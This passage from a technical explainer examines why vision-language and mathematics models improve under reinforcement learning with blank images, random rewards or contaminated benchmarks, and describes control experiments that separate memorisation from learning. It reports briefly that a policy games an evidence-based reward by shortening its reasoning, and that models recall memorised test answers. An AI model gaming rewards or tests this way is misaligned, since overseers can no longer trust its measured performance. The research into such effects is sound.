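|---|---|---|---|
| All in words | 9.9 | 18.3 | 20.9 |
| All in one image | 6.4 | 10.8 | 13.0 |

Blind training produced the larger gain on both versions. Xiang and colleagues emphasise that neither kind of training closed the accuracy gap between the text and image versions, which grew from 3.5 points to 7.5 after normal training and 7.9 after blind training. The gap grew partly because all the scores rose. The model's accuracy on the image version was 65% of its accuracy on the text version before training, 59% after normal training and 62% after blind training. By either measure, training with real diagrams did not make the policy better at handling diagrams.

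The same pattern appeared on other tests, though less consistently. On two mathematics benchmarks, MathVerse and MMK12, blind training often produced a large share of the gain from normal training, and sometimes a slightly larger gain. On the physics benchmarks PhyX and OlympiadBench, normal training was clearly better for Qwen3-VL-4B, so training on real images can add a benefit that text alone does not. These comparisons use each run's highest score, which tends to inflate the gains from both kinds of training.

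### Blank images, wrong images and missing text

In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 2,100 geometry problems. They damaged the training data in one of three ways: replacing every image with a blank one, swapping each image for a random one from the same dataset, or keeping the image and removing the text of the problem. They then tested the models on undamaged problems. The scores are average percentages over four visual mathematics benchmarks: MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and We-Math.

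| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Normal | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Random images | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| Text removed | 42.3 | 53.5 |

For the smaller model, each kind of damaged training produced about half of the normal gain. For the larger model, training on blank images produced 86% of the normal gain, and training on random images exceeded it by 0.7 points. However, the larger model's normal gain was only 2.6 points, and the table gives a single score for each setting, so the 0.7-point lead could easily be noise.

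A random image can act as a fixed signal only if it stays with the same problem throughout training. The policy can then use the image as a label for that problem, like the reused random numbers in the puzzle example, but this cannot explain gains on new problems.

The effect also appeared with other training data. With about 7,000 varied visual mathematics problems, blank-image training raised the smaller model's average from 39.7% to 46.8%, compared with 48.2% for normal training. With CLEVR, a set of questions about scenes made of simple shapes, the average was 42.2% after blank-image training and 43.2% after normal training.

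Policies trained on blank images still used images when tested. When Zhang and colleagues blanked out the test images, the blind-trained 7B model's score fell from 53.2% to 31.5%, and the normally trained model's score fell from 53.5% to 30.7%. The blind-trained policy also improved on tests with real images, so what it had learned did not depend on the blank image. In the earlier example with a constant vector, by contrast, most of the learned preference disappeared when the trainer removed the vector.

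Gao and colleagues reached a very different conclusion from Zhang and colleagues about how much trained policies need images. Without images, Gao and colleagues' GRPO-trained policy lost little accuracy, and their policy trained with DAPO, a related method, gained 3.5 points on MathVista, whereas Zhang and colleagues' normally trained 7B model fell from 70.0% to 33.4% on the same benchmark. Both groups used Qwen2.5-VL models but trained them on different data. Their scoring seems to differ too, since Gao and colleagues report 55.9% on MathVista for the untrained 7B model, while Zhang and colleagues report 67.0%. Neither result therefore shows how much such policies rely on images in general.

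### Where the gains come from

Memorising the training problems cannot raise accuracy on new problems, though a policy might memorise some answers while also learning something more general. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of such memorisation when they tested the policies on the training problems with the images blanked out. A policy that had memorised the answers during blind training should have done especially well on this test, but the blind-trained policy had no clear advantage over a normally trained one.

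Better formatting explains at most part of the gain. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, after Qwen2.5-VL-7B had reached 90% of the available formatting reward, it gained another 21.2 points on MMK12 with normal training and 19.1 with blind training. On MathVerse, it gained 9.6 and 3.9 points, respectively. Formatting may still matter a great deal in other experiments. On We-Math, the untrained 7B model scored 41.8% in Gao and colleagues' tests and 63.7% in Zhang and colleagues', but after GRPO training the scores were 66.1% and 68.4%. This may be because a strict marking script rejects many of the untrained model's answers, although the two groups also used different training data.

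A third explanation is that the text of a question contains clues to its answer, even when solving it properly requires the picture. Xiang and colleagues tested this by deleting text from the blind training problems. When they deleted a quarter of the text, Qwen3-VL-4B still gained up to 26.6 points on MathVerse and 19.0 on MMK12. When they deleted all of it, the gain was nearly zero on MathVerse and less than one point on MMK12. The physics results were noisier, but deleting all the text also brought those gains close to zero.

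Xiang and colleagues also deleted one kind of text at a time, such as numbers, formulas or answer options. In mathematics, the answer options were a noticeable source of clues, especially for Qwen3-VL-4B. In physics, no single kind of text accounted for the gain. They conclude that blind training relies mainly on the remaining text, including the style of the problems and the typical range of answers.

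However, deleting all the text removes both the problem and the clues in its wording. With no text and a black image, every prompt is practically the same, so the policy can neither practise the parallel-lines rule nor guess from the wording. The deletion test shows that blind training needs the text, but it doesn't show whether the policy uses the text to guess answers or to practise reasoning.

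Other results make general practice a more plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues' models gained 2.6 points when trained on diagrams without the text, so text is not essential if the policy has something else to reason about. Their CLEVR result is harder to explain by clues, because learning which answers are common in questions about cubes and spheres would rarely help with competition geometry. Better formatting or more careful reasoning could carry over.

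The MathVerse results suggest that what the policy learned was mostly about text. Blind training raised the 7B model's score by 3.9 points on questions that state most of the information in words. On three groups of questions that depend more on the picture, the changes were +0.3, −0.8 and +1.4 points. Either better reasoning from text or better use of clues in the wording could explain this pattern.

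Xiang and colleagues also considered whether training only on black images has a special effect. They masked between 10% and 90% of the training images and found gains at every level, though these didn't rise steadily with the share masked. This makes a special effect less likely, but it doesn't help determine whether the gains come from clues, formatting or practice.

### Medical questions with swapped images

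A policy's accuracy can also rise while its answers depend less on the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained with RLVR on 23,000 medical questions without images, and one trained with RLVR on medical questions with images. They took 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and asked each question three times, once with the right image, once with a plain grey square and once with an image from another question in the same benchmark.

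Image sensitivity here means the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when the right image is swapped for another, whether or not either answer is correct. The models always gave their most probable output, so random sampling could not change an answer.

| Version | Accuracy, right image | Accuracy, grey square | Accuracy, swapped image | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
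| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Trained without images | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

The version trained with images gained about 2 points of accuracy when shown the right image but 5 when shown the wrong one. Its image sensitivity fell on all four benchmarks, while its accuracy rose on two and fell on SLAKE and PathVQA. The overall accuracy gain is only nine more right answers out of 400, so the fall in sensitivity is the better-supported finding.

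Zafar and colleagues say that 60.2% of this version's answers ignored the image content entirely, but their measure doesn't justify such a strong claim. One of their questions asks whether a liver is normal, and a model that uses both scans may still give the same answer twice because both patients are healthy. The drop from 48.2% to 39.8% is more informative than either figure alone because all three versions answered the same questions.

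The clearest evidence that the model learned clues it could use without the right image comes from PMC-VQA, the source of its training questions with images. Its accuracy on new PMC-VQA questions rose from 50% to 57% with the right image, from 29% to 48% with a grey square, and from 25% to 44% with a swapped image.

Text-only training did not reduce image sensitivity, possibly because a policy trained without pictures has no chance to learn to ignore them. It also did not raise overall accuracy in this sample, but MedVLThinker, the project that released the trained models, had reported a gain of about 1.4 points from text-only training and only about 0.2 points from training with images. Zafar and colleagues' test, with 100 questions per benchmark, is too small to settle the matter.

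A model may describe an image without using it to reach its answer. The version trained with images made claims about the image's contents in 70% of its responses, and in about 61% of those cases its answer stayed the same when the image was swapped.

### Rewarding a difference between images

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a policy that guesses 130° gets the same reward as one that reads it from the diagram. Several researchers have tried to correct this by adding a term to the training objective that depends on how the policy responds to changes in the image.

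Gao and colleagues use three versions of each image: the original, a copy with random patches hidden, and a copy with added noise that leaves the content recognisable. The policy samples answers using the original image and receives the usual reward for correct ones. The trainer then calculates how probable each token in those answers would have been with the other two images. The objective favours token probabilities that change a lot when patches are hidden and little when noise is added.

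The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For probabilities p with the original image and q with the altered one, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

Suppose the policy gives 130° a probability of 80% and 50° a probability of 20% when it is given the full diagram, but gives each answer 50% when patches are hidden. The divergence is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. A policy that doesn't use the diagram gives the same probabilities in both cases, so its divergence is zero and it gets no bonus.

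A policy could earn the bonus by writing something quite different whenever patches are missing, even if the change isn't sensible and the policy reads the diagram no better. Gao and colleagues add a penalty for uncertain outputs on the altered images, to stop the policy from spreading its probability evenly over all tokens. This penalty may do harm, because the policy should be uncertain when the hidden patches contain the answer.

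In Gao and colleagues' own tests, the method raised the 7B model's average over ten mathematical and medical benchmarks from 65.4% with ordinary GRPO to 69.7%. The hidden-patch term alone gave 68.1%, and the noise term alone gave 67.0%. The full method gained 5.0 points over GRPO on the part of MathVerse that depends most on pictures, compared with 0.9 on MathVerse as a whole. We would expect this difference if the policy were making better use of images. The researchers also tested the competing methods themselves, and they trained only 3B and 7B models.

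*VES-RFT* (Hou, Li and colleagues) bases a reward on uncertainty instead. It measures the entropy of the model's decision with and without the image and treats the difference as the image's contribution.

### Removing only the relevant region

A policy may respond to changes in an image without using the part needed to answer the question. *Evidence-RL* (2026) therefore describes a reward that tests one region at a time. Its training photographs come with boxes drawn around objects, so for a question about the wheels of a car, the relevant region might be the box around the car.

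The policy samples an answer, and the trainer calculates the answer's log-probability given the full image. The trainer then erases the relevant region by replacing its internal representation with the average of its surroundings, and calculates the log-probability again. The fall, s, measures how much the answer depended on that region. The trainer repeats this for three other regions of the same size and compares the results:

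m = tanh((s for the relevant region − average s for the others) / standard deviation of s for the others)

The tanh function keeps m between −1 and 1, and a tiny constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero. The reward is then

R = (score for correctness) × g(m) + 0.1m

where g(m) rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as m increases, and equals ½ when m is 0. A right answer that depends on the relevant region therefore earns more than one that does not. In one example, two responses both correctly said "4", but one relied on what cars usually look like and earned 0.11, while the other drew on the visible wheels and earned 0.78.

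The signal is stronger for counting questions than for questions about whether an object was present. On counting questions, erasing the relevant region had more effect than erasing the others in 63.4% of cases with real images, and in 40.4% when the whole image was blank. On questions about presence, the figure with real images was only 55.0%.

*Evidence-RL* reports that the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%. The most informative comparison trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, with each reward separately, using the same data and number of training steps. Rewarding correctness alone lowered the average from 62.5% to 61.2%, whereas the evidence-based reward raised it to 73.8%.

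Part of this 12.6-point difference arose because the correctness-only run's score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions, fell from 66.2% to 36.0%. On VLMsAreBlind, a test of basic perception, both runs rose from 46% to about 73%, so the evidence term added almost nothing there.

The developers ran these tests too, and the results for a competing method, PAPO, show why independent tests would be valuable. PAPO is an earlier method that compares responses to full and corrupted images. It scored 67.2% in Gao and colleagues' tests, above GRPO's 65.4%. When the *Evidence-RL* team trained Qwen3.5-9B with PAPO, the model fell into repetitive loops and averaged 41.1%.

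Policies can also exploit an evidence-based reward. In one variant, the trainer averaged m over every token of the written reasoning, and the policy raised the average by cutting words that did not depend on the image. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens. The standard version avoids this by testing only the final answer.

Even the standard version can make a policy too dependent on images. Some questions in the ScienceQA benchmark come with a blank placeholder image, including one that asks whether a cement truck has a mass of 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The original model chose tons, but the trained one replied that it could not determine the answer from the image. The question can be answered without an image, yet *Evidence-RL* presents this reply as the intended behaviour.

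## What models gain from random rewards

Blind training removes information from the input but keeps the rewards accurate. Some researchers have done the opposite, giving a language model complete mathematics problems and rewarding its answers by coin toss. In several of these experiments, accuracy on test problems still rose, in one case by more than 20 percentage points.

A gain on fresh prompts rules out pure memorisation, but it doesn't prove that the policy learned from reward if random rewards can produce a similar gain. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's earlier training data, is another difficulty because a contaminated problem isn't fresh.

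In these experiments the reward is uninformative, whereas a fixed signal is an uninformative input. The experiments are therefore relevant to the puzzle team's case mainly because they show how much a policy can improve without information from the marks.

### Why random rewards cancel out on average

With a random reward, the trainer gives each answer a 1 or 0 regardless of its content, usually with equal probability, and draws a new reward each time the prompt reappears. These rewards have no pattern for the policy to learn, so training reward stays near 50%, and only accuracy on separately graded problems can rise.

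Suppose GRPO samples G answers to a prompt. Let s(i) be the gradient of log π(y | x) for answer i, and A(i) its advantage. The update follows the direction

ĝ = (1/G) Σ A(i)s(i)

In a group of four answers, rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 give advantages of +1, −1, +1, −1. The opposite rewards, 0, 1, 0, 1, are just as likely and reverse every advantage, so the two updates cancel on average. All 16 possible sets of rewards form such pairs, so the average advantage of each answer is zero, and so is the average of ĝ.

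*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result that holds even if the coin is biased. Every answer has the same chance of a reward, so all the advantages have the same average. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so that average must be zero.

A single update still usually changes the policy, because the rewards in a group of four differ seven times out of eight. Over hundreds of steps the policy takes a random walk, which can alter its average accuracy even though the steps cancel on average. For the earlier policy with one parameter and a logistic curve, moving the parameter up one unit from a success rate of 25% gives 47.5%, and moving it down one unit gives 10.9%. The average is 29.2%, which is above 25% because the curve bends upwards at that point. From 75%, the same two moves give an average of 70.8%, so the same noise can help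 a weak policy and hurt a strong one.

Practical training also differs from the simple case in its optimiser. Mao and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each step according to past gradients, so its steps don't necessarily average to zero even when the gradients do.

### Gains in Qwen, but not in Llama or OLMo

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. After 300 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by these amounts:

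| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, half the time | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a marked box | 13.8 |

The final version of *Spurious Rewards* (2026) gives the same figures for correct and random rewards. Of the paper's five rewards, only the random one has an average gradient of zero. The format and incorrect rewards depend on what the policy writes, so they can push the policy in a consistent direction.

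Shao and colleagues also tried random reward probabilities of 0.1%, 30% and 70%, and found similar improvements at different speeds. At a probability of zero, all the rewards in a group were equal, so the policy didn't change.

If the figures are typical, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. A 20-point gain in this model's MATH-500 score under a new training method therefore does not show that the model learned anything from the reward.

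The effect depended heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues trained eight other models with the same rewards. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, which gave weaker results. OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat unless the rewards were correct, and Llama models usually gained little or got worse when the rewards were uninformative. They also repeated Wang and colleagues' single-problem training on this wider set of models. It consistently improved Qwen models but often didn't improve the others.

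### Clipping and the habits a model already has

The final version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, GRPO's rule for limiting how far an update can move the policy. With a typical setting, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. A token that starts at 50% can gain ten percentage points before this happens, while a token that starts at 1% can gain only 0.2. On this explanation, clipping lets common behaviours grow more than rare ones, even when the rewards are random.

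Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python-like code as part of a solution, although it has no means of running it. The share of its MATH-500 answers that contained code rose from 65% before training to over 90% after training with uninformative or wrong rewards. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. When Shao and colleagues encouraged code directly, through prompts and through reward, accuracy also rose. This is good evidence that strengthening an existing behaviour can raise the score.

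However, more frequent use of code cannot explain the whole gain. At those two success rates, a model that uses code in 65% of its answers would score about 49%, and one that uses it in 90% would score about 58%. Even if every answer contained code, the score would reach only 60.9%, a gain of less than 12 points, while Shao and colleagues reported a gain of 21.4. The policy must also have become more accurate on answers with code, answers without code, or both.

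Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence against clipping as the cause in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping was active for at most 0.2% of tokens.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that, at their settings, the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is less persuasive than the runs without clipping, because a small correction that always favoured common tokens would accumulate over many steps, while the unclipped part averages out under random rewards.

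In one set of 55 OLMo runs by Mao and colleagues, no token reached the clipping limits, but five of the 15 runs that used random rewards and groups of four still gained more than ten percentage points. One of them rose from 16.0% to 85.5%. None of the 15 runs with groups of eight gained that much, although there was no such difference between group sizes in a larger exploratory sweep.

Clipping may still influence which runs succeed. Chen and colleagues found that clipping makes the policy's output less varied, but that lower variety alone does not guarantee a better score. The single-problem experiments support this, since encouraging variety without any reward made a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model more accurate.

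The gains may instead come from other shortcuts in the training algorithms, or from how researchers measure accuracy. Chen and colleagues attribute this view to Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and could make it worse. If this view is right, an algorithm that follows the true gradient more closely should show no gain. The unclipped runs are evidence against this as a general rule, because removing clipping brings GRPO closer to the true gradient.

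### Completing test problems from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's gains come mainly from contamination. They gave models the beginning of each test problem and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word. One MATH-500 problem asks how many positive integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B invented a different question.

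With the first 60% of each problem, the models completed these percentages exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. A model can't use mathematical skill to recover the missing words of a question, so Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems before.

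It remains unclear whether random rewards work by bringing out memorised answers, but Shao and colleagues' results offer some support. On AIME 2024, which Qwen can partly complete, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions date from after the models' training data, every reward that ignored the stored answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. Each exam has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

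Wu and colleagues tested the contamination explanation with RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic expressions of any length. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions, correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. The researchers conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500.

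RandomCalculation differs from competition problems in more than contamination, though. A typical RandomCalculation problem combines fractions, squares and large numbers, and one has the stored answer 8586.00036544592. Solving these problems depends on long, accurate calculation, and writing code without running it may help much less than it does on a competition problem. Random rewards could therefore fail on RandomCalculation because the model has less useful behaviour to bring out.

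Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's base models scored far lower when a question came in the official chat template, which presents it as part of a conversation. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only raised its score to what it could already reach without the template. The researchers treat this as a sign of recall, but a model that adapts to an unfamiliar layout could regain its reasoning ability as well as its memorised answers.

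### A circuit for retrieving answers

Evidence from inside the network also points to recall. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, tracked the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B as Shao and colleagues' incorrect rewards trained it. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

During training, Qwen's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, meaning that it got better at predicting these particular answers while getting worse at predicting mathematical text in general. For Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. Qwen's perplexity on LiveMathBench stayed high.

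Yan and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible. They copied internal values from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this restored. Copying the output of the feed-forward blocks, which many researchers regard as a store of facts, restored more than copying the attention heads did. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The researchers infer that the middle layers trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and the later ones adapt to it. They report that strengthening or weakening certain neurons in this circuit raised or lowered performance on contaminated problems.

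This is stronger evidence of where the change takes effect than of what the change is. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem would also meet that condition if the model had learned to present its answer properly or to solve the problem with code. They tracked perplexity under incorrect rewards, which carry information about the model's answers, so those measurements don't apply directly to random rewards.

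Scores on LiveMathBench rose slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan and colleagues found no sign that the model had memorised this benchmark, so they tentatively attribute the gains to better formatting or to ability the model already had.

### Do better models suffer less from wrong rewards?

Chen and colleagues explain how a model could gain from random rewards without contamination. Suppose a policy answers a problem 16 times, and a coin flip decides whether each answer is rewarded. If four answers are right, about six of the 12 wrong ones will be rewarded. If 12 are right, only about two wrong ones will be. Misplaced rewards therefore do less damage to a more accurate policy, so it is more likely to improve. They report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, which would be hard to explain by Qwen's memory of MATH-500.

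Less damage alone doesn't raise accuracy, so the explanation still has to identify what does. It also has to account for the correct answers that go unrewarded, since the better policy produces more of them.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the sampled answers alone explains which models benefit. They used OLMo-2 7B, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training. They compared a checkpoint from the end of pre-training with one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more mathematics and other selected material. Each checkpoint answered 500 arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same coin tosses, and repeated this 16 times.

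| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Both learners had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so that number cannot explain the difference between them. Something about the checkpoint itself also matters. The result doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' explanation for ordinary training, where a policy learns from its own answers and a better policy produces better ones.

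The averages are much lower than the best runs. With answers from the pre-training checkpoint, the mid-training checkpoint reached 80.0% once, but 13 of its 16 runs ended below 25%. Its average advantage over the other learner was 3.9 points (95% interval −5.1 to 14.8). With answers from the mid-training checkpoint, the advantage was 10.7 points (interval 3.3 to 19.0).

The scoring rule also affects which checkpoint looks better. After answering, a model may invent another question, and the main rule sometimes took a number from that extra text. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the first new question, the pre-training checkpoint started at 41.5% and the mid-training one at 14.5%. Random rewards then lowered the pre-training checkpoint's average to between 21% and 29% and raised the mid-training checkpoint's to about 39%, still slightly below the pre-training checkpoint's starting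 score.

The mid-training checkpoint used a requested answer marker in 93.5% of its responses before training with random rewards, and in only about half afterwards. This fits poorly with the idea that random rewards strengthen whatever a model does most. A plausible explanation is that some runs moved the model away from a response format in which it answered badly.

### Training on random tokens

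In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems in the training prompts with random tokens. They took the OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5% on 200 arithmetic word problems, and trained it for 500 steps with random rewards. Some prompts began with a fixed instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning, while others contained only random tokens. All tests used real problems with the instruction.

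| Training prompts | Runs | Average final accuracy | Best | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Problems with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

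Every prompt included the instruction except those made only of random tokens. One run trained on random tokens with the instruction rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while every score recorded during training without it was between 14.5% and 23%.

A string of random tokens has no right answer for a policy to memorise, and the reward carries no information either. The few large gains must therefore come from bringing out an ability the model already had, such as doing arithmetic step by step and stating the result clearly.

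However, training with the instruction usually did not help. On random tokens, runs with the instruction ended an average of three points below the starting score. Only the unrelated questions gave an average above 20.5%, and leaving out the best of those 16 runs would lower it to 19.1%. The instruction clearly made the changes larger. On random tokens, half of the runs with the instruction moved more than ten points up or down, while none of the runs without it did.

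Reporting only the best run hides this. If one run in eight gains more than ten points, as in the 32 runs on random tokens with the instruction, the best of eight runs will gain that much about 66% of the time, and the best of 32 about 99% of the time. Choosing the best run by its test score also adds information about right answers, which the random reward did not contain. Mao and colleagues show that choosing among N finished runs can add at most log₂ N bits, or five bits for 32 runs. That can be enough to distinguish a model that scores 68.5% from one that scores zero.

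The instruction in these prompts is a fixed signal, but it can still determine which behaviour the updates change. Without the instruction, the weights moved about as far, but accuracy on real problems hardly changed. The updates probably affected how the model continues strings of random tokens more than how it answers a mathematics problem. The experiment doesn't isolate the instruction completely, because Mao and colleagues also removed digits and words such as "solve" from the prompts made only of random tokens.

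Results for other checkpoints were just as uneven. The following table shows average gains on the arithmetic problems, with training on real problems:

| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Accuracy before | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 |
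| End of mid-training | 20.5% | +78.9 | −6.7 |

Correct rewards became effective during pre-training, before random rewards produced any large gains. Mao and colleagues regard a model's response to random rewards as a measure of ability it has but doesn't yet use. The measure is unsteady, however, because across 12 mid-training checkpoints the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded ten points at only three.

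Answer format also affects the scores. Of the 96 runs that used random rewards on mid-training checkpoints, 15 ended at 50% or higher. When the researchers also required the answer to appear on a separate line in the requested form, 11 of those 15 scored zero, because the models had given the right numbers in the wrong form.

### Recall, elicitation and the cases still in dispute

Recall of earlier training data is the best explanation for at least part of Qwen2.5-Math's gain on MATH-500. The model can recite many of the problems, its answers become more predictable while its general predictions get worse, and the gains shrink on newer questions. But no experiment has measured how much of the 21.4-point gain comes from recall. Writing code more often and handling the chat template better would also raise the score on the same problems, and both are forms of elicitation.

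OLMo's gains on newly generated arithmetic problems almost certainly come from elicitation. Mid-training included similar problems, so the model had probably learned the methods, but it is unlikely to have memorised the answers to these particular problems. The small improvement on LiveMathBench probably comes from elicitation too.

It is less clear whether MinervaMath is contaminated. Yan and colleagues analysed it as a contaminated benchmark because its scores changed so much under uninformative rewards. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of the text. Recall is still possible, because a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question. But the large gain alone is not evidence of recall.

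Researchers disagree on whether Llama benefits. Chen et al. report gains, while Shao et al. and Wu et al. found little benefit or a decline. When Mao et al. trained Llama-3.1-8B eight times on random tokens with the mathematics instruction, one run rose from 25.5% to 64.0%, but three fell to 3% or lower and the average dropped to 16.6%. Because results vary this much between runs, two groups that each train only a few models could easily reach opposite conclusions.

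## Control experiments that tell memorising from learning

In both the blank-image and random-reward controls, researchers changed one part of training, kept the rest the same and compared the results. A team can test its own policy the same way by changing the signal, the reward or the prompts. Each change rules out some explanations for a rise in reward, but not others.

The earlier example has 1,000 four-option training prompts and hints that are right 80% of the time. The team tests the finished policy twice, once with the real hints and once with the hint "C" on every prompt.

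| Policy | Training prompts, real hints | Fresh prompts, real hints | Training prompts, constant hint | Fresh prompts, constant hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint | 80% | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Has memorised | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Best constant policy | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Elicitation: could already solve 60% of prompts | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Swapping the hint exposes the hint-follower, because "C" is right on only a quarter of the prompts. It does not affect the memoriser, which only the fresh prompts expose. Distinguishing elicitation from learning requires changing the reward, because a policy that had learned from reward to solve 60% of the prompts would produce the same row in both tests.

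Real policies can mix these strategies. A policy that has memorised half of the training prompts and follows the hint on all others scores 90% on the training prompts and 80% on fresh ones. With the constant hint, it scores 62.5% on the training prompts and 25% on fresh ones. This 37.5-point gap is half the pure memoriser's 75-point gap because the policy has memorised half of the training prompts.

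### Swapping the signal at test time

Replacing the signal with a blank can lower accuracy simply because the policy was not trained on blanks, as in the earlier example with a constant vector. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the policy was using the signal's content.

Shuffling the hints, so that each prompt receives another prompt's hint, keeps every hint familiar to the policy and each value as frequent as before. If accuracy falls with blank hints but not with shuffled ones, the likely cause is that the blank is unfamiliar.

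Shuffled hints also have a drawback, because they actively mislead the policy. Suppose a policy can solve 60% of the prompts unaided but follows the hint whenever it gets one. It scores 25% with shuffled hints, and might score 60% with a blank that it has learned to handle. Shuffling measures how much the policy relies on the hint. To measure what it can do without one, a team can test it with a blank that it has already seen on a small share of the training prompts, but this has to be planned before training.

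### Retraining without the signal

Swapping the hint shows whether the finished policy uses it, but not whether the policy needed it to reach its score. To find out, the team trains again from the same starting model with a constant hint and tests the result on fresh prompts. The two answers can differ, as these four invented cases show:

| Role of the hint | Real hints | Constant hint at test | Retrained with constant hint |
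|---|---|---|---|
| Used and needed | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Used but not needed | 80% | 25% | 80% |
| Needed in training, no longer used | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| Neither used nor needed | 80% | 80% | 80% |

All scores are for fresh prompts, because a retrained policy can reach 100% on the training prompts by memorising them. A hint is used but not needed if the policy could have learned to solve the prompts without it, but following the hint was easier. The blank-image experiments resemble this case. Training without images produced most of the gain, yet some policies lost much of their accuracy without images at test time. A hint is needed only in training if it helps the policy find its first right answers to hard prompts that it later solves without the hint.

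A team can also retrain with shuffled signals, but it must reshuffle them on every pass through the prompts. Otherwise each prompt keeps the same wrong image or message, which can serve as a label unique to that prompt, like the reused random numbers in the puzzle example.

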